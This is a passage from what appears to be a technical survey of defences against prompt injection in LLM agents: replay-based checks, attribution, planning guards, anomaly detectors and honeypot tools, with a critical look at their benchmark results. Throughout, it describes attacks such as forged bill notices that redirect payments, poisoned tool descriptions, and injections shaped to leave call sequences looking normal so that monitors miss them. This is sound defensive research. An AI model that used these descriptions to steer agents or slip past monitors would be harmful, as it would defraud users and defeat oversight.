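MELON also can't detect attacks that need no tool call. Zhu and colleagues examined 66 attacks that got past MELON, and in 73% of them the attacker reached the goal through the agent's answer, for instance by getting the agent to recommend an expensive purchase. AttriGuard excludes such attacks from its scope because they need no tool call.

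The paper's full title calls the defence "provable", but the proof covers an enlarged version that averages the results of n different neutral tasks. Hoeffding's inequality bounds the chance of a false alarm by exp(−2n(θ − μ)²), where θ is the alarm threshold and μ is the average similarity in harmless sessions. With 100 neutral tasks, θ = 0.5 and μ = 0.3, the bound is about 0.03%. However, the inequality requires the results to be independent, and here the same model would read the same text 100 times, so its mistakes would tend to coincide. The enlarged version would also need 100 extra runs at every step.

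The standard version raised false alarms on 9 of AgentDojo's 97 harmless tasks. In one, a user asks the agent to pay the bill in a file, as in the running example, and the bill includes a polite request for a bank transfer to the supplier's account. The agent follows that request in the masked run too, so both runs propose the same payment and MELON stops it. In all nine tasks, the user sends the agent to outside content for its instructions, and Zhu and colleagues argue that these alarms point to real security risks. Their argument is fair when a user tells an agent to carry out every item on a web page. It is less persuasive for the bill, because a banking agent needs to be able to pay ordinary bills.

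### Weakening the outside text: AttriGuard

AttriGuard keeps the user's task visible and weakens the outside text instead. Whenever the agent proposes a tool call, the guard does the following.

1. **Rewrite.** A second language model rewrites the newest tool output to make it less commanding while keeping its facts. AttriGuard stores the rewritten version, so it has to process each output only once.
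2. **Replay.** The agent gets the same task and the same record of its own past actions, but with the rewritten outputs in place of the originals, and proposes its next calls again.
3. **Compare.** If the replay contains no call to the same function, the original call fails. If it contains the same function with the same arguments, the call passes. If only the arguments differ, a judge model looks at the user's task and both versions and decides.
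4. **Run or block.** A call that passes goes ahead. A call that fails returns an empty result and a warning to the agent to stay on the user's task, and the session continues.

The rewriting has three levels. Level 1 turns code-like structures into ordinary sentences, because agents are trained to produce them when calling tools and can be especially sensitive to them. Level 2 also changes commands and second-person address into third-person description, so an order to send a report becomes a statement that the text mentions sending one. It also deletes any claim that a message comes from somebody addressing the assistant. Level 3 also removes reasons and preconditions, such as a claim that the agent must do one thing before it can do another.

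With GPT-4.1-mini as the agent, an attack that poses as the user and names the agent's tools succeeded 12.17% of the time at level 1 and never at levels 2 and 3. But the share of harmless tasks the agent completed fell from 76.5% at level 1 to 70.6% at level 2 and 67.7% at level 3. The main experiments by He and colleagues used level 2.

The replay holds the agent's past actions fixed, so the main difference between the two runs is the wording of the outside text. If the replay started from the beginning, the runs would also differ for harmless reasons, such as the agent checking a calendar before an inbox in one run and after it in the other. These differences would accumulate and look like signs of an attack.

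The comparison is tolerant because an agent may summarise the same document in different ways. When He and colleagues required identical arguments, the agent completed 64.7% of harmless tasks instead of 70.6%, and security did not improve.

He and colleagues also tested a simpler design that drops the replay and has the agent work from the rewritten text. It stopped every attack, but the agent completed only 61.8% of harmless tasks because rewriting sometimes damages details that a tool needs. In AttriGuard, the agent acts on the original text, and the system uses the rewritten copy only for checking.

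*AgentSentry* (2026) combines the two kinds of test. It replays a step under all four combinations of original or masked task and raw or cleaned tool output. The replays have no side effects, so a check doesn't send any payments or emails.

### AttriGuard's results on stock attacks

He et al. tested AttriGuard with four models and compared it with 13 other defences. On AgentDojo, none of four stock attacks succeeded against it. They reported a utility loss of about 3% and about twice the token use of an undefended agent. Before the test, they removed 62 of 944 attack cases and 4 of 96 user tasks because these fell outside what AttriGuard is meant to stop.

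The paper's abstract gives the 0% figure for both benchmarks, but its appendix reports quite different results for the second, Agent Security Bench, from which He and colleagues sampled 400 attack cases. The table shows attack success rates (%) averaged over the four attacks.

| Agent's model | No defence | AttriGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5 Flash | 52.1 | 17.0 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 87.9 | 40.4 |
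| Qwen3-32B | 86.1 | 51.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 43.9 | 38.2 |

He et al. attribute the remaining successes to the benchmark, which counts any use of certain sensitive tools as a successful attack, even when the user's own message asks for it. AttriGuard treats the user's message as trusted, so it allows these calls. This explanation is plausible, and it would account for why the results barely change on Llama. But He et al. don't report how many of the remaining successes are calls the user asked for, so the 0% figure is well supported only on AgentDojo.

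Even there, the gain over a good prompted judge is small. PromptArmor, which asks a model to find and delete injected text, let through 0.54% of the attacks on Gemini and 1.05% on Llama in the same tests. It took about two thirds as long as AttriGuard on Gemini and less than half as long on Llama. The stronger argument for AttriGuard is its resistance to attackers who adapt to the guard. When the agent ran on Gemini, these attackers succeeded 6.6% of the time against AttriGuard and 82.0% of the time against MELON.

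### Finding the passage responsible

AttriGuard rewrites all the outside text at once, so when a call fails the check, you can't tell which passage caused the call. Two related methods look for that passage and remove only it.

CausalArmor acts only when the agent proposes a "privileged" action, such as sending, writing or executing something. Kim, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalArmor*, remove the user's request and then each tool output in turn, and measure how much less likely the action becomes each time. For a piece of context X and a proposed action Y, the score is

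Δ(X) = [log P(Y | C) − log P(Y | C without X)] / |Y|,

where C is the full context and |Y| is the length of the action in tokens. In a harmless session the user's request should have the highest score. After a successful injection its score collapses and one tool output takes over. CausalArmor flags any output whose score exceeds the request's score minus a margin that the defender sets. A language model then cleans the flagged output, the guard blanks out the reasoning the agent wrote after reading it, and the agent tries again. Blanking the reasoning matters because an agent that has already talked itself into the attacker's step may repeat it even after the injection is gone.

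Commercial models don't expose their probabilities, so a small open model computes the scores in a single batch. Kim and colleagues report near-zero attack success on AgentDojo and on a second benchmark, DoomArena, with utility and speed close to those of an undefended agent. Payments to accounts named in a bill look like a hard case for the scoring, though. The agent can't produce the supplier's account number without the bill, so removing even a genuine bill should make the payment far less likely. A mistake does less harm than with MELON, because CausalArmor cleans the text and lets the agent retry.

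At every step, the agent names one to three tools it expects to need next, and ActGuard compares the next call with that forecast. If the call uses a different tool, ActGuard hides relevant passages one at a time and measures how much this reduces the agent's preference for the unexpected tool over the expected one. If the tool was expected, ActGuard searches earlier outputs for the source of the call's arguments. In both cases, a separate model reads the suspect passages, ActGuard hides any that the model confirms as injections, and the agent proposes a new action.

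*ActGuard* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on AgentDyn, a benchmark with longer tasks in which outside text sometimes contains legitimate instructions. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, attack success fell from 51.1% to 2.1%. Without the search for the source of arguments, attack success on one part of the benchmark rose from 3.0% to 24.5%, which is good evidence that checking only the choice of tool misses many attacks.

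### Planning from trusted input alone

Another approach is to decide which calls are acceptable before any outside text arrives. PlanGuard gives a separate planner the user's request and the list of tools, but no tool outputs. The planner predicts which calls the request will need. When the agent proposes a call, PlanGuard allows it if it matches the plan exactly and blocks it if the plan doesn't include that tool. If the tool is in the plan but the arguments differ, a verifier model decides whether the difference is harmless.

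In *PlanGuard*, Gong and Deng (2026) tested this on InjecAgent's 1,054 attack cases. They told the agent to obey any command it found in a tool's output, so that the model's own resistance to attacks wouldn't hide the guard's effect. Attack success fell from 72.8% to 0%, with a false-positive rate of 1.49%. The low false-positive rate depends on the verifier. With exact matching alone, PlanGuard wrongly blocked 27% of harmless cases in one half of the benchmark and 38% in the other. Exact matching can fail when, for example, the planner writes a date as "last_week" and the agent writes "lastweek".

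Gong and Deng call it mathematically impossible for an injection to affect the plan. This is true of injections in tool outputs, but the guard also relies on a verifier, which reads the agent's tool-call arguments and stated reasoning, both written by a model that has read the injection. The planner also reads the tool definitions, so a poisoned description could still affect the plan.

Plans made in advance also work less well for open-ended tasks. If a user asks an agent to read an email and deal with it, nobody can list the right calls beforehand. Wang and colleagues compared complete plans with next-step forecasts on AgentDyn. Without an attack, complete plans matched what happened 10% to 16% of the time, depending on the model, while next-step forecasts matched 59% to 72% of the time. These numbers probably exaggerate the difficulty for PlanGuard, because a complete plan is much harder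 to match than a single step and PlanGuard doesn't require a particular order. Still, PlanGuard's low false-positive rate was measured on a benchmark of fairly simple requests, and defenders shouldn't expect the same rate on open-ended ones.

AttriGuard would also miss calls caused by poisoned tool descriptions. It rewrites what tools return but not their descriptions, so a poisoned description would steer the replay just as it steered the original run, and the agent would make the same call again.

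Shi and colleagues built Tool-Guard to defend against this attack. A language model first checks whether each proposed call is a sensible next step for the user's request and whether its arguments have a known source. If a call fails, Tool-Guard moves the tool to a separate list and has the agent plan the step again twice, once with only the tools on that list and once with only the others. It doesn't ban the tool, because in their banking example the email tool is harmless and the backup tool's description is the poisoned one. The agent can still send an email if the task needs one, but it decides without seeing the backup tool's description.

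Over five runs on AgentDojo, attack success averaged between 0.4% and 1.5% on three models. When Shi and colleagues tested GPT-4o with the checks but without the separate planning, attack success stayed at 2.1%, but the agent completed only 55.7% of harmless tasks instead of 72.2%. So the checks, which are prompted judges, stop the attacks, and the separate planning lets the agent continue its work afterwards.

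### Costs and false alarms

The table compares each method with an undefended agent. The tests used different models and benchmarks, so only large differences mean much.

| Method | Extra computation | Time per task | Effect on harmless work |
|---|---|---|---|
| MELON | About 2× the model calls | 1.4× (Gemini), 2.1× (Llama) | False alarms on 9.3% of tasks |
| AttriGuard | About 2× the tokens | 2.8× (Gemini), 2.9× (Llama) | Tasks completed: 57.6% to 67.4% (Gemini), 59.8% to 54.4% (Llama) |
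| PlanGuard | One planning call, plus a verifier call when arguments differ | Not reported | False alarms in 1.5% of cases |
| Tool-Guard | 1.45× the tokens | 3.7× | No false-positive rate reported |
| ActGuard | About 1.25× the token cost | 2.0× | Tasks completed: 46.7% to 48.3% |

He and colleagues measured the times for MELON and AttriGuard while the agents were under attack. Their token counts cover only the agent and leave out the models that rewrite text and judge arguments, so AttriGuard uses more tokens than the table shows. MELON doubles the calls but doesn't always double the time, because it can run its masked copy in parallel with the original. CausalArmor should add little computation in sessions with few privileged actions, since it does nothing until the agent proposes one.

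AttriGuard's results on harmless tasks also show how noisy these measurements are. The Gemini agent completed almost ten percentage points more tasks with the guard, although a guard that can only block calls is unlikely to make an agent much better at its job. AttriGuard also adds an instruction to make independent calls together, which may have helped. The test set had only 92 harmless tasks, so ten points is about nine tasks.

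All methods that rerun the agent have trouble with long tasks, because every legitimate call is another chance for two runs to differ by accident. If each call had a 1% chance of a false alarm, independently of the others, a task with 18 calls would have at least one false alarm about 17% of the time. AgentDojo's travel tasks need up to 18 calls, and on those the Llama agent completed roughly 20% fewer tasks with AttriGuard than without it. He et al. suggest asking the user to confirm a flagged call instead of blocking it. That would let the agent finish many of these tasks, if alarms are rare enough that the user keeps reading them.

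### What the user authorised

In variant A of the bill attack, AttriGuard's rewriting would leave a bill that only mentions an administrative requirement. In the replay, the agent should propose the payment but not the email to the stranger, so the payment passes the comparison of function names and the email fails. PlanGuard would also block the email, because a plan for paying a bill doesn't need the email tool.

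With variant B, the false notice about bank details, the replay would probably produce the same payment to the same account, and the call would pass as an exact match. This is because AttriGuard's rewriting deliberately preserves names and numbers, and a notice that the supplier has a new account contains hardly any command to remove. If the notice relied on pressure, which an attacker can avoid, the rewriting might weaken it enough that the replayed payment went to the account printed on the bill. The two calls would then have different recipients, and the judge is instructed to block a call whose target contradicts the replay's.

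He and colleagues exclude the forged bill under a wider rule. AttriGuard doesn't cover requests in which the user explicitly lets outside content fully decide either an action or an argument that amounts to the attacker's whole goal, such as a request to complete the to-do list in a file. It does cover requests in which outside text decides only part of the matter. If a user asks the agent to email Alice when a web page is in English and Bob otherwise, the page's language may determine which of them gets the email, but an email to Carol would still count as an attack.

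Variant B falls under the exclusion on the most natural reading of the request. The user asked the agent to pay the bill in a file and gave no account number, so the number has to come from the file, and the number is all the attacker wants to control. But the user presumably meant to pay the supplier, and may never have agreed that a notice in the file could override the account printed on the bill. On that second reading, the notice is steering the agent and AttriGuard should stop it. The request fits both readings because people who ask an agent to pay a bill don't usually say what to do if the file gives two account numbers.

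Rerunning the agent without a supplier's notice of new bank details can't show whether the notice is genuine, and neither can a judge who sees only the file. A supplier who has changed banks and a thief can write the same notice, and the payment would depend on it in the same way. Comparing runs shows which text a call depended on, but determining whether the user was willing to rely on that text requires information about the user and the supplier.

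None of the published methods handles both the genuine notice and the thief's notice correctly. MELON would probably stop both payments, as it stopped the honest bill in AgentDojo, while AttriGuard and Tool-Guard would probably allow both. ActGuard would trace the account number back to the notice, but its verifier's instructions list an account number for paying a bill as an example of harmless text. Gong and Deng acknowledge the problem and use almost the same example, a request to pay the bill in an email. PlanGuard's planner can confirm that the user wants a payment, but it doesn't receive the email, so it can't determine which account is right.

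The user can narrow the gap by delegating less, for example by naming the supplier's account in the request. PlanGuard's plan then contains the account number, and a payment to any other account goes to the verifier. With AttriGuard, the notice would have to override the account the user gave, which takes more forceful wording and gives the rewriting more to remove.

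## Learning what normal tool use looks like from harmless sessions

When an agent does similar work every day, a defender can use its logs to find sessions that don't fit the pattern. This is called anomaly detection, and it needs no examples of attacks, only sessions believed to be harmless. It can also use information that a judge or a replay of the current session lacks, such as which accounts the agent has paid before.

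The defender fits a model to the order and arguments of tool calls in the harmless sessions, and to the flow of data from one tool's output into another tool's arguments. The model gives each new session x a score S(x), which is higher the more the session departs from the logs, and the guard raises an alarm when S(x) exceeds a threshold η. To choose η, the defender scores harmless sessions and picks a value that only a small share of them exceed. With 1,000 harmless sessions and a tolerated false-positive rate of 1%, η lies between the 990th and 991st lowest scores. The rate will hold only if future harmless sessions resemble the logged ones. The defender can't work out from harmless data what share of attacks the guard will catch.

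### TraceAegis: rules extracted from past traces

*TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) builds a model of normal tool use from the logs of a gateway between the agent and its tools. It uses only the order of the calls and each tool's inputs and outputs. One of the test agents works for a clinic. It takes a patient's description of symptoms, uses a triage tool to find suitable departments, and fetches a checklist from each one.

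A patient with ankle pain and anxiety may need both orthopaedics and psychiatry, and the agent can query them in either order. TraceAegis sorts the tools into levels so that it treats neither order as abnormal. Each tool starts at the earliest position it has in any past trace. The algorithm then adjusts the levels so that no tool sits more than one level below the tool before it, and applies each change to every other trace containing that tool. In the clinic, all the departments end up on the same level, so TraceAegis treats them as interchangeable. It then splits a visit to two departments into two units, each running from the symptom tools to one department.

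A language model turns these units into rules. For each unit, it identifies the main behaviour and the conditions that led to it, for example that a knee symptom led to an orthopaedic referral. It then merges units with the same tool sequence into broader rules, for example that knee or arm pain leads to an orthopaedic referral.

TraceAegis flags a new session if it contains a unit that never appeared in the logs. If all the units are familiar, a language model compares their conditions with the rules, and TraceAegis flags the session if they don't match. An agent that suddenly searches the file system for sensitive files would fail the first check, on order. One that sends a patient with foot pain to the ear, nose and throat department would pass the first check but fail the second, on conditions.

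Liu and colleagues describe TraceAegis as building its levels and rules from past normal traces alone, without labelled attacks. Each agent needs its own profile. The traces in their experiments were normal because they wrote valid tasks and the tools gave the expected responses. Zavrak (2026), in *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, lists TraceAegis as supervised and dependent on labelled templates for each scenario, which doesn't match Liu and colleagues' description.

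They tested TraceAegis on the clinic agent and on a second agent that files purchase requests, using 1,300 harmless and 300 abnormal traces for each. The best F1 scores, defined as 2PR/(P + R) for precision P and true-positive rate R, were 0.965 for the clinic and 0.936 for purchasing (the paper's introduction swaps the two). On the clinic traces, the language model behind the best result scored 0.850 without TraceAegis. The published figures are consistent with a test on 300 harmless sessions per agent, of which TraceAegis wrongly flagged 10 (3.3%) for the clinic and 18 (6%) for purchasing.

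Splitting traces by level matters more than the rules, since the clinic score fell from 0.965 to 0.756 without the splitting and to 0.908 without the rules. TraceAegis also caught 132 of 140 altered call sequences in a technology company's test of its own agent, though Liu and colleagues give no false-positive rate for that test. All three agents follow fairly fixed workflows, which suits a method based on repeated patterns.

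### Skynet and Trajectory Guard: learned scores

*Skynet* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) replaces written rules with a neural network. It turns each session into a graph. Each node is a step, such as a plan or a tool call, and includes a summary of that step, with the tool used and whether the call succeeded. Edges show when one step came before another, delegated to it or supplied it with data.

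For training, Zhang and colleagues make altered copies of each harmless graph. Some alterations keep the session valid, such as swapping two independent steps. Others break one regularity, such as making a step take its data from an unusual source or extending a loop of retries. The network learns to place a session close to its valid copies and far from its broken ones. The training uses no real attacks, but it does depend on the developers' ideas about what attacks change.

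Skynet then groups the harmless sessions into 150 clusters. A new session's score is its squared distance to the nearest cluster centre,

S(G) = minₖ ‖z(G) − cₖ‖²,

where z(G) is the network's representation of the session and cₖ is the centre of cluster k. Using many centres makes a large difference, because harmless sessions can differ a lot from one another. With only one centre, Skynet caught 65.6% of abnormal sessions instead of 94.8%.

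Zhang and colleagues trained Skynet on 4,494 harmless sessions and set its threshold using the same sessions' scores. It raised five false alarms on 562 held-out harmless sessions (0.89%) and caught 89.4% of 808 abnormal sessions from three other benchmarks. Scoring a completed session took about 0.08 seconds on average.

Advani (2026) trained a smaller detector, *Trajectory Guard*, on 5,752 harmless sequences of steps. One part of the network learns which plans go with which tasks. Another compresses and reconstructs each sequence, which should work poorly for sequences unlike those in training. Advani reports F1 scores of 0.88 and 0.94 on two sets of sessions into which GPT-5 had inserted wrong steps. Standard outlier detectors reached at most 0.69, because they averaged all the steps in a session, which diluted any unusual one.

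Trajectory Guard's training uses no attacks, but Advani chose its threshold to maximise F1 on a validation set that included anomalies generated by GPT-5. The detector therefore relies partly on automatically generated labels. It flagged 86% of the attacked sessions in RAS-Eval, a security benchmark, but that test had no harmless sessions, so we don't know how many harmless sessions it would have flagged.

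### Call content and separate test tasks

Zavrak investigated which parts of a session make an attack detectable. The best detectors in this study are supervised, meaning they learn from sessions labelled harmless or attacked. Comparing these detectors shows what a log needs to contain, but their accuracy doesn't indicate how well a defender could do without labels.

Zavrak represented each session as a graph with one node per tool call. Edges connected consecutive calls, and calls where text from one tool's response reappeared in another's arguments. In one version, each node held only metadata: the tool's name, the length of the response and a number computed from the arguments. In the other, each node held text embeddings of the arguments and the response.

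The main test used 605 harmless and 3,797 attacked sessions from RAS-Eval, covering 80 tasks. Zavrak first divided the sessions at random, so the same task could appear in both training and test data, and then repeated the test with no tasks shared between the two. The table gives the AUROC of one type of graph network.

| What the detector received | Random split | Separate tasks |
|---|---|---|
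| Metadata | 0.898 | 0.640 |
| Content of arguments and responses | 0.992 | 0.891 |

Splitting the data at random inflated the AUROC of a classifier that used only metadata by 25.8 percentage points. Different tasks use different tools, so a classifier can learn to recognise the tasks in its training data instead of what an attack looks like. On new tasks, the metadata classifier did only modestly better than guessing. Most attacks in RAS-Eval replace arguments or falsify responses, while the agent keeps calling the same tools.

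The graph added little. A network that received the content without the connections between calls scored 0.896, while three graph networks scored between 0.891 and 0.917. XGBoost, a standard method that combines many decision trees, scored higher than all of them, at 0.975. It caught 92.7% of attacks with a false-positive rate of 7.1%.

Zavrak also tested whether pretraining a network on harmless sessions could reduce the number of labels needed to fine-tune it. With 10% of the labels, the pretrained network reached an AUROC of 0.686 on RAS-Eval, compared with 0.800 for one trained from scratch. With all the labels, the two were about equal. Harmless sessions did not reliably reduce the number of labels needed here, but Zavrak used them only for pretraining, whereas Skynet scores sessions by their distance from normal.

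The RAS-Eval results may still be too optimistic. All the attacked sessions came from one language model and the harmless ones from eight, so a detector could partly be recognising a model's writing style. On ATBench, which has 503 safe and 497 unsafe sessions, Zavrak's best AUROC was only 0.784. That classifier caught 61% of attacks and wrongly flagged 21% of harmless sessions.

This makes Skynet's result on ATBench look suspiciously good. It caught 82.7% of the same 497 unsafe sessions with a false-positive rate of 0.89%, without any labelled attacks. However, Zhang and colleagues took all their harmless sessions from simulations of household chores, science experiments and online shopping, and did not test Skynet on ATBench's safe sessions. Skynet may have flagged many of the unsafe ones only because they came from an unfamiliar benchmark. Its low false-positive rate is therefore evidence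 only about sessions like those it was trained on.

### Harmless sessions that look unusual

Suppose the banking agent's logs contain only sessions in which it reads a bill and pays it. If the user then asks it to pay a bill and email a copy to an accountant, TraceAegis would flag this harmless session because no logged session includes sending an email. For the same reason, it would also flag variant A, an attack in which planted text causes the agent to email account data to a stranger.

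Agents with varied work can produce many such false alarms. *AgentSentry* tests TraceAegis on AgentDojo with three models, and TraceAegis wrongly intervened in 34% to 36% of harmless tasks. With GPT-4o, the share of harmless tasks completed fell from 78.4% to 60.8%. TraceAegis did reduce the share of attacks that succeeded, from 26% to 39% without a defence to between 1.9% and 2.8%. The developers of a competing defence ran the test, and AgentDojo has only 97 harmless tasks, which offer little repetition to learn from. Even so, the false-positive rate is at least five times what TraceAegis's own developers found on fixed workflows, and the work of an agent that handles whatever its user asks is closer to AgentDojo's tasks than to a fixed workflow.

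Mistakes by the agent also look abnormal. One of Skynet's three test collections consists of 200 sessions that failed without any attacker, for instance because the agent planned badly or invented a fact. Skynet flagged all 200. Zhang and colleagues count these flags as correct because they want to detect failures as well as attacks, but for a security team looking for intruders, all 200 would be false alarms.

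A detector that looks for a pattern typical of attacks will raise false alarms if the pattern is also common in ordinary work. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026) tested a detector that in practice flagged any session in which the agent looked something up in its memory before sending a message. It flagged 52% to 58% of harmless sessions in which stored facts were available. Some models routinely check their memory before they act, so the false-positive rate depended heavily on which model ran the agent.

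### Attacks that look normal

In variant B, the agent reads the bill and makes one payment, as usual, and only the account number is the attacker's. Skynet's graph would look much like an honest payment's, since its nodes summarise the steps and the data still flows from the file to the payment tool. In TraceAegis, the sequence would match a normal one, and the session would satisfy a rule that a bill with an amount and an account number leads to a payment.

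Zavrak's results suggest that attacks changing only a tool's input are hard to catch even with labels. A supervised detector caught 37% of these attacks in RAS-Eval, compared with 87% of those that changed both the tool's input and its output. The 37% figure is uncertain because it comes from a single run with 57 input-only attacks. The detector probably misses many of them because replacing one file path or identifier changes the text embedding only slightly, and harmless sessions vary by as much.

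The detectors trained on harmless sessions are more likely to miss an attack when the sequence of tool calls looks normal. Skynet caught 74% of ATBench's indirect prompt injections, compared with all 25 cases of malicious tool behavior. TraceAegis caught every purchasing anomaly with an unfamiliar sequence. When the sequence was familiar but the request went to the wrong division, it missed 20 of 150 anomalies with its best models and 86 with the smallest. In the AgentDojo test, the attack that succeeded most often against TraceAegis was worded like documentation for the agent's tools, which can leave the sequence of calls looking valid.

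If the detector stores specific values, it can use past payments as the second source that variant B requires for the account number. A supplier's genuine change of bank would also raise an alarm, but that is a sensible time to ask the user. For a supplier the agent has never paid, the detector would have no earlier account number to compare.

*Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira, Damianakis and colleagues, 2026), a different system from AgentSentry, uses past values in a similar way. Its guard records whether each argument came from the user, a trusted tool or an untrusted one. A classifier allows or blocks the clear cases. For the rest, the guard allows a call if its sensitive values are already on a list and come from a trusted source, and otherwise uses a language model to compare the call with the user's request. On AgentDojo and AgentDyn, it blocked 94.3% of successful injections and allowed about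 95% of harmless sessions. One version of the classifier uses hand-written patterns of malicious behaviour as well as harmless sessions.

If the bill comes from an untrusted source, even the supplier's real account number wouldn't qualify for automatic approval. Both the honest payment and variant B would go to the language model for a decision, unless the classifier had already decided the case. Sequeira and colleagues exclude ambiguous requests from their guard's scope, such as "pay the bill" when there are several invoices.

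Some attacks, like the email package that secretly copied every message, don't appear in the agent's trace at all. King, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security*, recorded both the agent's trace and the requests its tools made to the operating system, such as opening a file or a network connection. For tools that silently leaked data through logs, ten detectors averaged an AUROC of 0.59 using the agent's trace and 0.98 using the operating-system record. Most of these detectors were trained on labelled attacks, so the results show that the operating-system record holds more evidence of these leaks than the agent's trace, but not how well a detector trained only on harmless sessions would use it.

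### Attacks already in the logs

Neither Liu and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues test what happens when the supposedly harmless logs contain attacks, though their designs suggest what would go wrong. Zhang and colleagues assume that the defender has a representative set of harmless sessions.

TraceAegis keeps every relationship between tools that it finds in the logs. If variant A occurred while the defender was collecting logs, its sequence of calls would become part of the profile, and a later attack with the same sequence would pass the check on order. When the language model merges conditions into a rule, it drops those that appear in few sessions, which offers some protection. But it merges only sessions with the same sequence of tools, so if no harmless session shared the attack's sequence, there would be none in the group to make the attack's conditions rare.

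Skynet could learn to treat repeated attacks as normal in another way. It has 150 cluster centres for 4,494 training sessions, or about 30 sessions per centre, so a few dozen nearly identical attacks might get their own centre. Later copies would then receive very low scores. Attacks scattered among the logs could instead raise the threshold. If the defender lets 1% of training sessions exceed it, 45 logged attacks with the highest scores would use up that 1%, and the threshold would rise to about the score of the most unusual harmless session. The guard would then raise fewer false alarms, which could look like an improvement, but it would miss more of the subtle attacks.

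## Training a guard on labels that no person wrote

A detector trained only on harmless sessions never learns what an attack looks like. Training on labelled attacks would fix that, and a program can supply the labels if it planted the attacks itself or set traps among the agent's tools. Such a label records a narrow fact, for example that the agent called a fake tool or that a page contains inserted text. The defender has to assume that this fact correlates with a real attack.

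### Traps among the tools

A honeypot, an old idea in network security, is a decoy that only an intruder has reason to touch. *AgentShield* (Rassul and Rashid, 2026) applies the idea to agents. It adds three fake tools to the agent's list, with names so plainly malicious that no ordinary task would call for them. It also plants five fake credentials, such as a password and an access key, and checks whether any appear in a call's arguments. Finally, it uses lists of allowed values, so that a payment to an unlisted account or an email to an unlisted domain raises an alarm. The checks run before each call, use no extra language model and add less than 50 milliseconds.

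Rassul and Rashid tested this on AgentDojo with four models as the agent and 176 attack prompts in English, Kurdish, Arabic and a mixture of English and Kurdish. The main evaluation ran 128 of the prompts in each of AgentDojo's four environments, for 512 runs per model. The other 48 prompts represent attackers who know about the traps. AgentShield raised an alarm in only 26% to 37% of runs, which Rassul and Rashid attribute to agents ignoring most of the attacks. It caught 117 of the 129 attacks they count as successful on GPT-4o-mini and all 125 on GPT-5-mini. It raised no false alarms in 485 harmless runs.

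The counts of successful attacks, 129 for GPT-4o-mini and 125 for GPT-5-mini, don't match the attack success rates that Rassul and Rashid give elsewhere in the paper. Over the same number of undefended runs, those rates are 10.0% and 0.0%, or about 51 successful attacks and none. They probably used a looser definition of success for the larger counts, but the paper doesn't state it. If that definition overlaps with what the traps detect, such as a payment to an unlisted account, the detection rates are partly circular.

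The false-positive result is also weaker than it looks. The 485 runs are 97 tasks run five times each, all with GPT-4o-mini. Treating every run as independent gives a 95% interval for the false-positive rate with an upper limit of 0.79%. Using the same formula with the 97 tasks as the sample raises that limit to 3.8%.

Most of the alarms came from the lists of allowed values, which fired 458 times across the four models, while the fake tools fired 82 times. Somebody has to write those lists, and since there were no false alarms, the lists must have covered every account and address that the agent used in the harmless runs. A list of known supplier accounts would block variant B of the bill attack, in which a false notice changes the account number, but it would also block a legitimate payment to a new supplier.

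### What the trap-trained classifier measures

Fake tools set as traps can also provide training labels. Rassul and Rashid trained a random forest, another classifier built from decision trees, on sessions that the fake tools had labelled as attacks. It achieved an F1 score of 0.996 on held-out sessions. It scored 0.990 when trained on the GPT agents and tested on Llama and DeepSeek agents, and 0.997 when trained on English attacks and tested on the other languages.

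These scores measure how well the classifier recognises sessions in which the agent triggered a trap. Rassul and Rashid say that their evaluation excludes compromises that avoid every trap, which made up 12 of the 129 successful attacks on GPT-4o-mini. A defender would want a classifier for those sessions, since the traps already catch the others. An F1 of 0.99 therefore doesn't show whether the classifier adds anything to the traps used to train it.

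The classifier's 30 features make some generalisation plausible because they describe the agent's behaviour, such as how many tools it called, how many of these read or wrote data, and whether it gathered data before writing. An agent that collects account data and then emails it to a stranger, as in variant A, could show this pattern without triggering a trap. But the paper doesn't say whether the features exclude calls to fake tools. If they don't, they partly reveal the label the classifier is trained to predict. The classifier would probably miss variant B either way, because the features that the paper describes don't include argument values.

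The classifier's transfer between models isn't convincing evidence that it learned a general pattern of compromise, though Rassul and Rashid cite it as such, because the traps stayed the same. All four agents had the same fake tools and faced the same attacks, so a classifier that had only learned what a call to a fake tool looks like would transfer just as well. The transfer test may also have been small. The paper doesn't report how many attack sessions it contained, and in the main evaluation the Llama agent never called a fake tool and the DeepSeek agent did so eight times.

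Traps remove the need for an annotator, but they still need attacks to produce labels, so a company whose agent rarely encounters an injection would collect labels very slowly. The attacks in these experiments were staged.

### Sessions written in matched pairs

A language model can instead write the whole session, including the attack. *StepGuard* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces a generator called StepGen that produces safe and unsafe versions of the same session. StepGen first picks a type of risk, a type of mistake, a type of harm and 8 to 15 tools, mostly from public MCP servers. A model then writes a plan in which exactly one step is the first unsafe action, and StepGen discards plans with none or several. The same model turns the plan into a session by playing both the agent and the tools. If the risk is an injection, StepGen puts the planted text in a tool's output, never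 in the user's request.

StepGen then rewinds to just before the unsafe step and writes two other continuations, one in which the agent refuses and one in which it recognises the risk and finishes the user's task safely. The three versions are identical up to that step, so a guard has to tell them apart by what the agent did, not by the topic, the tools or the presence of an injection. StepGen also writes a separate harmless session with the same tools, so that the guard doesn't learn to treat a payment tool as a warning sign.

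A labelling model marks every action as safe or unsafe and gives reasons. A program checks each group's format, confirms that the planned unsafe call took place, and traces each argument to its declared source. A language model then scores the group from 0 to 3 on six criteria, including whether the unsafe step is the right one and whether the tools' responses are believable. To pass, a group needs at least 14 of 18 points and no zeros. In the batch of injection attacks, 5,048 of 5,250 groups passed the program's checks, and only 1,630 of those also passed the model's scoring.

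Filtering discarded 69% of the material, but one model, GLM-5.1, did the planning, acting, labelling and auditing. If it is wrong about what a user has authorised, the same error can appear in the plan, the label and the audit score. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that the data may inherit the model's errors, and they report no human audit of the training labels.

They trained StepGuard, a model with four billion parameters, on 3,000 of these examples and then used reinforcement learning (training by reward) on another 4,000. After the first stage it was too suspicious. It judged 91.1% of unsafe cases correctly but only 69.3% of safe ones. The second stage therefore gives more weight to whichever class the guard is currently worse at. Let g be its accuracy on safe examples minus its accuracy on unsafe ones. The weights are

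w(safe) = 1 + λ · max(−g, 0) and w(unsafe) = 1 + λ · max(g, 0),

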